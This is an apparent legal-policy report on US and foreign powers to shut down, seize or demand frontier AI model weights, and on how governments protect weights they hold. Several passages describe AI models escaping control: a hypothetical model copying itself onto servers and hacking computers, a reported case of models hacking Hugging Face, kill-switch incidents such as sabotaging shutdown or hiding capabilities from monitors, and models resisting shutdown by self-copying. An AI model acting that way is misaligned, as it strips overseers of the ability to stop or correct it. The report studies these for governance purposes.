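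To take control of a data centre, a president would need the power over wire communication, because a data centre is not a radio station. That power applies only if he proclaims "a state or threat of war". Under the U.S. Code's *Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*, he may then close a wire facility, remove its equipment, or authorise a department to use or control it. The power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does, and the government must compensate the owner.

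JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) warns about how much the president can do under section 706 without asking Congress. The most plausible use of section 706 for AI would be to cut the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world, which would leave a model running but isolated. The president would have more trouble arguing that the chips running the model are a communication facility, because they calculate rather than transmit. Even if a court accepted this argument, the temporary power to use or control equipment would not allow the government to keep a copy of the files on it.

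Congress has been much clearer when it wanted to allow a takeover. In a July 1918 resolution, it let the president take possession of telephone, telegraph, cable and radio systems and operate them during the war. The resolution set a time limit and required payment. President Woodrow Wilson put the telephone companies under the Post Office, which ran them for a year. A later congressional report noted that this authority was no longer in force. A similar law for AI would have to name model weights, say whether officials could copy them or only run them, and require officials to delete any copies afterwards.

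### Military orders and seized plants

One of the two seizure laws that Truman declined to use, the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, still exists. It lets the president order "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or for the government's atomic energy work. He can place the order with any company able to produce them, and the company must give it whatever priority he sets. If the company refuses, or does not supply the kind or quality ordered, he may take "immediate possession of any plant, mine, or other facility" and operate it to produce the goods.

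A data centre is probably a "facility", and a drive containing weights could be an "article". But this law is about supplying the military, so it would not support a safety test of a model the military had no authority to buy. The government pays rent for the plant, which implies that it will return it. The law does not say that officials can keep the owner's designs or other secrets, although a developer that filled an order for a copy of the weights would already have handed one over.

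The procedure is slow for orders that would cost more than $25 million, because the president must notify the armed services committees and wait until Congress has been in session for 60 days. A licence for a few thousand employees might cost less than that, but a full copy of a frontier model would almost certainly cost more.

The *Industrial mobilization* section of the U.S. Code has no such waiting period. It lets the president order products from any company able to make them, and seize a plant if its owner will not make "arms or ammunition, parts thereof, or necessary supplies for the armed forces". It applies only in wartime or when war is imminent.

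In 1943 Congress let the president seize plants equipped for the "manufacture, production, or mining" of things useful to the war effort. President Franklin Roosevelt used this law to seize shops from Montgomery Ward, a retail and mail-order company that had defied the government's labour board. A federal judge ruled that the law did not cover the company because a retailer does not produce anything. An appeals court disagreed by two votes to one, but the Army returned the shops before the Supreme Court could decide. An AI developer could similarly argue that it provides a service and does not manufacture articles.

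The Defense Production Act's seizure power, which Truman's lawyers found cumbersome, expired in 1953. While Congress keeps the Act in force, its main remaining power lets the president make companies accept and prioritise government orders needed for national defence. The president could try to use this power to order a copy of a model, but the developer would object that a duty to put a customer first does not require it to sell something it has never offered to anyone.

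### Three emergencies

Judges would probably treat a temporary shutdown more leniently than a permanent transfer, because a developer can restart its model but cannot take back weights that have been copied. The table applies Jackson's categories to both actions under current law.

| Emergency | Temporary shutdown | Permanent copy for the government |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model spreads beyond its developer's control | Congress silent, unless a foreign interest brings in IEEPA | Probably against Congress's will |
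| A developer refuses military terms | Probably against Congress's will | With Congress's authority if a military supply law covers the order; otherwise against its will |
| Foreign spies are copying the weights | With Congress's authority to block the spies; less clear for the developer's own systems | Probably against Congress's will |

Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented servers in several states and starts breaking into other computers. The president orders the developer and the cloud companies to shut it down. No statute addresses this situation or forbids the order, and the danger is immediate. A judge would probably be reluctant to stop a shutdown that lasted only days.

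If the president also kept the weights for study, the government would argue that Congress left the question open because it had never considered AI models. The developer would reply that Congress has passed several laws on seizing business property, each with conditions, and that the president had met none of those conditions. Jackson's opinion favours the developer. The government also has less need for a copy in this case, because the developer can give officials the model's digital fingerprint to help them find the stray copies.

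A seizure after a developer refuses the military's terms would be the closest to *Youngstown*. Suppose a developer will not let the armed forces use its newest model for surveillance, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and the president seizes the weights. Jackson concluded that a president could not respond to a lawful disagreement over supplies by taking a facility and running it "upon Government-imposed terms". Shutting the model down would be even harder to defend, because it would not supply the troops.

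The president would have a much stronger position if he first placed a formal order under one of the military supply laws. The developer might then argue that it had offered to supply the model and disagreed only about how the military could use it. The government would answer that a model with restrictions is not the "kind or quality" it ordered. No court has decided whether a limit on use is part of a product's quality.

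IEEPA is best suited to cases in which foreign spies steal a model. Presidents have used it to block the property of foreign hackers since 2015, when Barack Obama declared an emergency over cyberattacks from abroad. The president could freeze the spies' bank accounts and forbid American companies to rent servers to them. If the theft counted as an attack on the United States, he might also be able to confiscate servers the spies owned in the country, along with any stolen copy on them.

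An order to disconnect the developer's own data centre would have a weaker legal basis. The government would have to argue that the spies had acquired a property interest in the weights by stealing them, or persuade a judge to accept a short interruption that Congress had neither authorised nor forbidden. Moving the weights to a government building for safekeeping would be harder to justify, because the confiscation power covers only the attackers' property. The developer would probably agree to a disconnection anyway, since it would also want to stop the theft.

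### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress could make shutdowns lawful without authorising seizures. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Lieu says in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from his office, that the government must have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models".

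The bill covers AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down.

The homeland security secretary could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One type of incident is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Other types count even if no harm results, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding a capability from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. The order must be proportionate to the incident but has no fixed end date.

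A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity data, notify users and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify this through an audit, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The bill does not require the company to hand over a copy of the weights, but the secretary could subpoena testimony and documents, which would raise the question of whether weights count as documents.

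The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also seek review by the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill's text allows orders only after an incident has happened, although the sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes orders against systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". It is also unclear whether a company that sells one model would be covered for another that it uses only internally. The definition of an incident excludes events during structured testing, which may rule out the Hugging Face attack because it began in a test of OpenAI's models. The government could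 argue that the exclusion should end once a model escapes the test, but the bill does not say so.

If Congress passed the bill, a shutdown that followed its procedure would have Congress's authority. A president who took the weights after the same incident would be in a weaker position than he is now, because Congress would have considered what should happen to the weights and told the developer to preserve them. The government could reply that the bill does not rule out other procedures. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would make its own procedure the only one available for restrictions meant to prevent an imminent catastrophe.

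If the House or Senate voted the bill down, a developer could compare the vote to Congress's 1947 rejection of a seizure amendment and argue that a shutdown order was against Congress's will. The argument would be much weaker if the bill expired in January 2027, because most bills expire without a vote. Rejecting this bill would also reveal little about Congress's view of seizing weights, which the bill does not propose. A vote against the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would let the energy secretary demand weights, would be better evidence.

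Even a lawful order might not stop a model that had already spread. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models may resist a shutdown by copying themselves across the internet or disabling the switch. The bill puts its duties on the developer, which cannot switch off copies on machines it does not control.

### Should the government own frontier AI?

Some politicians want the government to have a permanent role in AI companies, not just emergency powers. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that it own half of the large ones. Trump administration officials have held preliminary talks with developers about shares or profit-sharing, according to reports cited in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its author, Adam Thierer, opposes both outright ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and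 arrangements such as shareholdings, which he calls "soft" nationalisation.

Supporters of public control argue that a model able to disable a power grid is too dangerous for a private board to manage, particularly if competition pushes the company to release it early. A government that ran the laboratory could test every checkpoint without having to bargain for access. Supporters also argue that the public should share in the profits if AI replaces a lot of workers.

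Thierer answers that officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and that competition is better at finding which ones work. He also worries about free speech, and prefers broad taxes and general regulation. A government that owned half of a developer would have a conflict of interest, because it would lose money whenever its testers delayed a release. Public ownership could also remove an outside check on the government's use of AI. A private developer can refuse to let its model be used for mass surveillance, but managers appointed by the president probably wouldn't refuse.

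In September 2026, officials mostly supported measures less drastic than seizure, such as the White House accord and a power to block unsafe models. Even the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would only require the Energy Department to study nationalisation.

Owning shares would not automatically give the government access to weights. Shareholders can vote, elect directors and inspect some company records, but they have no general right to a copy of the company's product. To get access, the government would have to negotiate for it as a condition of the investment or control enough of the board to order it.

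A president who seized weights would also need people and computers to use them. After Truman seized the steel mills, they kept running because their managers and workers stayed at their jobs. AI engineers could resign, and the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans forced labour, would prevent the government from making them stay. Officials would also need the software that runs the model and, often, the cooperation of a cloud company that owns the chips.

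The government could overcome these problems for a limited test. The Energy Department's laboratories have specialist staff and large computers, including El Capitan in California, which has more than 40,000 processors suited to AI. Engineers might have to adapt the model to run on them. Serving a model to millions of users, or training its successor, would take far more equipment and the developer's experts. Without those experts, a seized model could fall behind competing models within months.

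## Does a demand reach weights or developers in another country?

A developer cannot avoid an American demand by storing its weights abroad, because courts consider whether the developer controls the weights, not where they are stored. A foreign regulator can also make demands of an American developer that sells in its market, but often it can enforce them only by fining the developer or barring it from that market. What two governments want from a developer may also conflict. In September 2026, for example, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to British testers until American agencies had examined them.

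### Control, not location

The rule comes mostly from cases about bank records. A federal court in New York stated it in *In Re Harris* (1939): "The test is one of control, not of location." In *First National City Bank of New York v. Internal Revenue Service* (1959), the IRS used an administrative summons to seek records from the bank's branch in Panama. The appeals court ruled for the IRS, presuming that a company controls its own records unless it clearly proves otherwise. The rule therefore applies to administrative summonses as well as grand jury demands. A developer whose engineers can load its weights from a server in Ireland would struggle to prove that it does not control them.

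Foreign companies that operate in the United States face similar demands. In *Marc Rich & Co., A.G. v. United States* (1983), a grand jury investigating tax evasion subpoenaed the records of a Swiss commodities trading company by serving its American subsidiary. The company refused, and the federal appeals court in New York upheld a fine of $50,000 a day. Swiss authorities then seized the papers to keep them in Switzerland.

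The US Department of Justice's *criminal resource manual 279 subpoenas* calls subpoenas for records held abroad "Bank of Nova Scotia subpoenas", after a Canadian bank whose Miami office received one for records kept in the Caribbean. The Eleventh Circuit upheld a contempt finding and a $1,825,000 fine against the bank in *In Re Grand Jury Proceedings the Bank of Nova Scotia* (1984).

A company does not necessarily control documents held by other companies in its group. Riker Danzig's *SDNY Holds That a Defendant Is Not Required to Produce Documents* describes a 2014 case in which a New York judge found that a company owned all or most of its subsidiaries' shares but did not control their documents, because the subsidiaries ran themselves independently. The American sales office of a French or Chinese developer might have even less control over its parent's weights. An agency would then have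 to serve the parent and show that an American court had jurisdiction over it.

Location still matters for physical searches. A federal search warrant generally covers only places in the United States, so the FBI would need Irish police to help it search a data centre in Ireland.

### When foreign law forbids compliance

Sometimes a company can obey an American court only by breaking another country's law. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), people injured in an Iowa plane crash sued two French manufacturers and asked for evidence held in France. A French law made it a crime to supply such evidence for foreign lawsuits. The Supreme Court held that American judges could order production anyway, but should first consider:

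- how important the evidence is to the case;
- how specific the request is;
- whether the information originated in the United States;
- whether there is another way to get it;
- how far each country's important interests would suffer if the other prevailed.

A demand for one named model would be specific, and the information would be American in origin if the developer had trained the model in California. The developer's best argument would be that hosted testing could provide the same evidence. The foreign government could also explain its objections to the court. Canada, Britain and the Cayman Islands filed briefs in the Bank of Nova Scotia litigation.

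Courts have reached different results when a demand for records conflicts with foreign law. In *In re the Chase Manhattan Bank* (1962), the Second Circuit refused to make a bank break Panamanian law to produce records. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., similarly protected a bank that was not suspected of a crime. *U.S. Court of Appeals for District of Columbia Differs with 11th Circuit* (Abbell, 1987) contrasts that court's approach with the Bank of Nova Scotia rulings. But in March 2019, a federal judge in Washington ordered three Chinese banks to produce records in an investigation into North Korean finance, and the appeals court agreed. *Obtaining Records from a Foreign Bank* discusses the judge's ruling.

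Foreign laws on business secrets give a developer a weaker excuse for withholding its own weights than they give a bank for withholding its customers' secrets. In *In Re Uranium Antitrust Litigation* (1979), the Northern District of Illinois noted that a company could disclose a business secret without breaking Swiss law if the person with an interest in the secret consented. A developer could usually give that consent for its own weights. But it could not waive a law that protects the state, such as China's Data Security Law, which forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval.

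### What the CLOUD Act covers

The control test is decades older than the CLOUD Act of 2018, which people often cite as the source of American power over data held abroad. Congress passed the Act to settle a narrower dispute. In 2013 investigators obtained a warrant under the Stored Communications Act for a customer's emails, which Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft argued that the statute did not apply abroad, and an appeals court agreed. The CLOUD Act amended the statute in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, which then dismissed it as moot.

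The CLOUD Act requires communications and cloud providers to disclose customer data that they control, wherever they store it, when investigators serve a valid demand. The Act may cover chat logs that a developer keeps for its users, but the developer's own weights are not customer data, so an agency that wants them still needs a subpoena power or a warrant that covers them.

If the developer rented storage from an American cloud company, investigators could serve that company with a demand for the weights, even if the server were in Ireland. Because the weights would be a customer's files, investigators would in practice normally need a warrant, and therefore probable cause, to obtain their contents. Justice Department guidance from 2017 also tells prosecutors to approach a business directly, where practicable, before its cloud provider. If the developer kept the encryption keys, the cloud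 company could supply only an unreadable file.

European law may discourage the cloud company from complying. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data stored in the EU when that would conflict with EU law or a member state's law. The Act allows some demands, including those based on a treaty. Because the duty falls on the cloud provider, an American agency has another reason to serve its demand on the developer instead.

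The CLOUD Act also lets approved foreign governments serve orders directly on American providers in serious criminal cases. Britain has had such an arrangement since 2022, but its orders are not allowed to target American companies, so UK AISI could not use the arrangement to get an American developer's model.

### How the EU reaches an American developer

The EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company or its servers are. A developer from outside the EU must first appoint a representative there in writing, unless its model is open and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can send its requests to the representative, the developer, or both.

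The developer's representative in Europe must keep the model's technical documentation and cooperate with the AI Office, but it does not have to hold the weights. The Commission can therefore serve a demand on the representative, but only the developer can give testers access to the model. If the representative believes that the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

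If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it, and courts in EU countries can enforce the fine against its assets there. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties, so a developer with no assets in Europe might never pay.

Exclusion from the EU market is a stronger sanction than a fine. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion, €4 billion of it from the EU, would risk a fine of up to €600 million by refusing access but would give up €4 billion a year by leaving. But a developer with few European customers might prefer to leave. The Commission could still pursue breaches from before its departure, but would have no authority over models the developer never supplied in the EU.

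Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a developer can stay outside the rules by clearly excluding the EU from a model's distribution. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, it takes on the developer's duties, but it could not give officials access to weights it had never received.

Anthropic supplied Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, and The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had no access to it. The model was therefore probably not on the EU market, so the AI Office would have had little basis for demanding a test.

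### When a foreign test is an export

Sending weights to testers in London is an export under American rules, but not every export needs a licence. A Biden-era rule would have created a control category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes. A developer could therefore usually send weights to a friendly government without a licence, unless the Commerce Department required one by letter, as it did for two Anthropic models in June 2026. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the restriction also covered cyber defenders from international partners.

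Storing weights abroad is not necessarily an export, because the rules exempt unclassified files that are encrypted end to end and not stored in certain countries. But the exemption would not cover giving a foreign tester the key, which would provide access to the weights.

The law is less clear when the weights stay in the United States and British staff test them over a network. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 Commerce Department rule under which "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A tester who only sends prompts sees none of the weights. Recording activations reveals more about the model, and the government would have a stronger argument that this is a release if the tester could use the activations to reconstruct the model.

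The government could also point to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on many of another model's answers. The essay compares model access to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people cannot easily read. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes object code, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. The essay argues that the risk of distillation likewise should not make access to a model a controlled release.

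If British testers examined the weights in a secure room in San Francisco, a developer might extend this analogy to them, since people cannot read weights either. This argument is weaker because the essay treats weights as the underlying technology, so access to them is probably a release.

### The request concerning UK AISI

UK AISI tests models by agreement with their developers, so it depends on those developers and, in practice, on their government. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute's roughly 100 employees had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

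Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a September letter to a parliamentary committee, but said the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes his letter and Anthropic's explanation that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations."

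Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico that the US government wanted to secure its own systems first, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model.

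The request was to delay British tests rather than forbid them, but a delay can have much the same effect when testers have only a few days before a model's release. The administration had a plausible security reason, since a model that finds unknown software flaws could expose American systems. But British testers have found weaknesses that American companies then fixed, so a delay could leave similar weaknesses unfixed for longer.

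None of these reports mentions a statute, order or licence requirement behind the request. It is also unclear whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Mint says the company appears to have followed the request, but Anthropic did not mention the government when it gave its reason.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In December the institute published test results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), but publication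 alone does not show that it tested the model before release.

Asked how long the access would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. A day later, Conner still considered it an open question whether the unpublished American framework would restrict such sharing.

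Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expects the access to shrink because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", The Next Web reports. Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads South Korea's AI Safety Institute, told MLex that American influence over releases such as Mythos had caused unease among the leading national institutes.

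### Source code clauses in trade agreements

Some trade agreements limit a government's power to demand a foreign company's source code. Their drafters were mainly worried about countries that made companies reveal their code in exchange for market access. The terms vary across the USMCA (the United States, Mexico and Canada), the CPTPP (eleven Pacific countries and Britain) and the EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement.

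| | USMCA | CPTPP | EU-UK agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments may not do | Demand source code as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | The same, but only for mass-market software not used in critical infrastructure | Demand source code, whether or not as a condition of sale |
| Algorithms | Protected if "expressed in that source code" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Main exceptions for regulators | A specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, with safeguards against disclosure | No specific exception for inspections, but governments can require changes to code and use general and security exceptions | Demands by courts, competition authorities and regulators protecting the public's safety online, plus general and security exceptions |

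If Canada required every American developer to submit its source code before selling a model there, the United States could object that the USMCA forbids this. Canada would reply that it is conducting a specific examination of each model, which the agreement allows as an exception. The United States would answer that a demand covering every product is a condition of sale, which the agreement prohibits. A demand made after an incident would fit the exception much more easily.

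Trade agreement clauses on source code probably do not protect weights, because the ordinary meaning of "source code" does not include them. In the USMCA, an algorithm is a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem. That could describe the calculations written in a model's code, but the weights are numbers used in those calculations. A developer that argues for a narrow reading of "source code" in the EU AI Act would also struggle to argue for a broad one in a trade agreement.

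An American developer cannot use such a clause against the European Commission, because no trade agreement between the United States and the EU contains one. In 2023 the United States also withdrew its support for a source code rule in World Trade Organization talks, saying it needed room to regulate technology at home. Even where a clause applies, a developer generally cannot enforce it and has to persuade its government to bring a complaint.

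### One developer, three jurisdictions

Suppose a California developer sells Model B in the EU through an API and keeps the weights in a rented data centre in Canada. The Commission, investigating a systemic risk, asks to fine-tune the model on the developer's machines for four weeks.

The Commission can make the request because the developer sells the model in the EU, and it can send the request to the developer's representative in Dublin. It has no similar authority over the Canadian data centre, which only stores the weights. If the developer lets the Commission's experts work remotely, the weights stay in Canada, and the developer can argue that it has not released them to anyone. Sending the Commission a copy from Canada would still raise an issue under American export rules, because those rules also cover the movement of American technology between foreign countries.

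Now suppose the Commerce Department sends the developer a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner uses Model B. The developer faces American penalties if it gives the Commission access without a licence and a European fine if it does not give access. The EU AI Act has no express exception for conflicts with foreign law. The developer should apply for a licence, document any refusal and offer the Commission whatever evidence it can lawfully share. The Commission might then reduce a fine, but it could still restrict a model whose risks it could not assess. The developer might have to withdraw Model B from Europe, though the letter would already prevent it from serving most customers there.

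If the FTC demanded the same weights with a valid subpoena, the developer could not refuse merely because the weights were in Canada. A Canadian statute lets the attorney general forbid the production of records to a foreign tribunal when significant Canadian interests are at stake. If that happened, an American judge would apply the factors from Aérospatiale, and Canada would have only a modest interest in a model that an American company trained in California. Unlike the other two governments, Canada could obtain the weights without serving anything on the developer in California. Its police could get a warrant and copy them from the data centre if they had evidence that the weights would help solve a crime.

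## What protects weights once the government holds them?

Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's trade secrets, and it lets agencies refuse to release weights to the public. But it gives a developer no clear right to have its weights deleted, to be notified of a breach or to collect damages if hackers steal the government's copy. Federal agencies and AI developers have both had serious security failures. The protection of a developer's weights therefore depends heavily on the terms it obtains before handing them over.

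### The Trade Secrets Act

The main criminal protection is the Trade Secrets Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Disclosure of confidential information generally*. It applies to federal officers and employees who learn a company's secrets through their work and disclose them without legal authority. The offence is a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine (usually capped at $100,000), or both. Offenders must also lose their jobs, though prosecutions are rare.

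The Act punishes disclosure but not poor security. An official who emailed the weights to a friend would commit a crime, but one who left them on a badly protected server, where hackers found them, probably would not.

The Act also does not cover contractors in general, only a few specific groups outside the ordinary federal workforce, such as agents who help the Justice Department with antitrust investigations. If CAISI hired a private laboratory to test a model and one of the laboratory's employees disclosed the weights, the Act would probably not apply. An employee who stole the weights to sell them could still face up to ten years in prison under a separate law on trade secret theft.

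### How a developer can stop a release

A developer cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act itself, as the Supreme Court decided in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler had given reports on the make-up of its workforce to a defence agency, and it sued to stop the agency from releasing them under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records.

In Chrysler Corp. v. Brown, the Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but do not require them to, and that the Trade Secrets Act, as a criminal statute, gives companies no right to sue. But Chrysler could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which has courts set aside agency actions that are "not in accordance with law", including disclosures that violate the Trade Secrets Act. A company can use this kind of lawsuit to block a planned release, but not to recover damages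 after a leak.

FOIA's Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtains from a company. Most courts required proof that releasing commercial information would probably cause substantial competitive harm, until the Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

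Unreleased weights easily meet the first condition, and a written promise from the agency would meet the second. The federal appeals court in Washington held in *CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan* (1987) that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least as much as Exemption 4, so an agency generally can't choose to release exempt weights unless another law authorises it.

Test results have weaker protection. Exemption 4 covers information obtained from a company, so it may not cover conclusions that CAISI's own staff reached by running the model. The agency could still withhold passages that revealed the developer's secrets, or rely on another exemption if the results were classified.

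Executive Order 12600, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1987, requires agencies to notify a company when they may have to release its confidential information in response to a FOIA request. The company can object, and an agency that overrules the objection must explain why and give notice before the release. That gives the company time to file a lawsuit like Chrysler's. However, the order itself creates no enforceable rights and applies only to FOIA requests.

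### Other agencies, Congress and the archives

The Trade Secrets Act does not stop an agency from using a model for its own work if the agency discloses nothing, though such use might be a taking. Statutes and valid regulations can also authorise agencies to share trade secrets with each other, and Executive Order 12600 does not require them to tell the developer when they do.

Congress can ask for the weights too. FOIA expressly does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. In *Exxon Corp. v. FTC* (1978), the appeals court in Washington refused to stop the FTC from giving energy companies' secrets to congressional committees, because it presumed the committees would handle them responsibly. An agency that promises confidentiality should therefore at least promise to warn the developer of such a request and to offer the committee a briefing instead of a copy of the weights.

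The Federal Records Act forbids agencies to destroy federal records without following a disposal schedule approved by the National Archives. If weights count as a record, an official who deleted them on the date agreed with the developer could break the law. The agreement should state that the copy is on loan and still belongs to the developer, and before the weights arrive, the agency should settle with the Archives whether they count as a record.

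### Who pays after a leak?

The government is immune from lawsuits unless Congress has waived its immunity. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue over some wrongful acts by federal employees, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement. A developer's claim would be strongest if an official had published its weights. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), a drug company alleged that the FDA had posted the company's trade secrets on the agency's website. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. let the case proceed, because officials have no discretion to make a disclosure that the law forbids.

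The developer would have a harder case if hackers stole the weights, because the government would argue that how much to spend on security and which systems to protect first are policy choices. The developer would need to identify a specific mandatory rule that officials had broken, such as a requirement to encrypt the file.

A takings claim would also be difficult. Monsanto's case showed that the government may have to pay when it breaks a promise of confidentiality, but it concerned the government's own decision to publish and use data. If foreign spies stole the weights, the government would argue that it had taken nothing. A contract that made the agency responsible for any loss would be much more useful, because the developer could then sue for breach.

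### A stronger law for statistics

Federal law protects data that people and companies supply for official statistics much better. Under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) of 2002, an official who wilfully discloses such data can be imprisoned for up to five years and fined up to $250,000. The Act also covers contractors who work as an agency's agents.

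An agency that collects data under a CIPSEA pledge may not use it in identifiable form to regulate or prosecute the company that supplied it, unless that company gives informed consent. The data is also exempt from FOIA.

CIPSEA covers information collected to describe groups without identifying their members, so it would not cover a test of a single model. A new testing law could copy CIPSEA's penalties and its coverage of contractors. Copying its ban on regulatory use would be more debatable, because the ban would encourage developers to cooperate but could leave officials unable to act on a dangerous result.

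### RAND's five security levels

In a 2024 study, RAND defined five security levels for weights according to which attackers a system can probably withstand. It based them on interviews with more than 30 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights. Each level includes the measures of all lower levels.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
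| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login and records of access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or moderate efforts | Weights kept on servers instead of personal devices, and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of security |
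| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network and eight independent layers |

RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted a standard meant to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They also treat the model itself as a possible insider that might try to copy itself out, which any agency testing a model would have to guard against.

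Developers publish few details about their security, so outsiders have to estimate it. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* guesses that OpenAI was slightly above SL2. It accepts Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 but considers that level inadequate.

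*Closing the AI Security Gap* placed the leading companies at roughly SL3 by 2026, and credited Anthropic with a few SL4 measures, such as letting only approved programs run. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* refers to SL4 in its security recommendations for the industry. If the SL3 estimate is right, developers' systems are not built to stop a determined foreign government.

No public assessment rates American government systems on RAND's security level (SL) scale, and their security varies widely. Meeting the federal standard for cloud systems that hold highly sensitive unclassified data is only one of the measures RAND lists for SL4, and protection equal to that of top secret intelligence is only one of those for SL5. An agency could therefore meet either standard and still fall short of the corresponding level. A top secret network would protect weights much better than an agency's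 office network, but meeting either standard does not prove that a network could withstand a top-priority attack.

### The government's breaches

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages federal employment, discovered that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, personnel records on 4.2 million current and former employees, and the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. American officials blamed China. The hackers had used login details stolen from a contractor. OPM had been slow to require multifactor login, although its inspector general had warned for years about weak security.

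The victims sued under the Privacy Act, and the government and a contractor agreed to a $63 million settlement in 2022. The Act protects individuals, not companies, so an AI developer could not sue under it.

In 2016, hackers exploited a software flaw in EDGAR, the SEC's system for company filings. They stole unpublished earnings announcements, some of which companies had submitted as test filings, and passed them to traders. The SEC later alleged that the traders had used 157 announcements to make more than $4.1 million. The agency did not disclose the breach until September 2017.

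The leak of NSA hacking tools is the closest comparison to stolen weights, because the tools were working products that others could use immediately. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them in August 2016. In May 2017, attackers used one of the tools to spread WannaCry, malicious software that infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. The NotPetya attack a month later used the same tool and cost organisations an estimated $10 billion or more. The government has never publicly explained how the Shadow Brokers got the tools.

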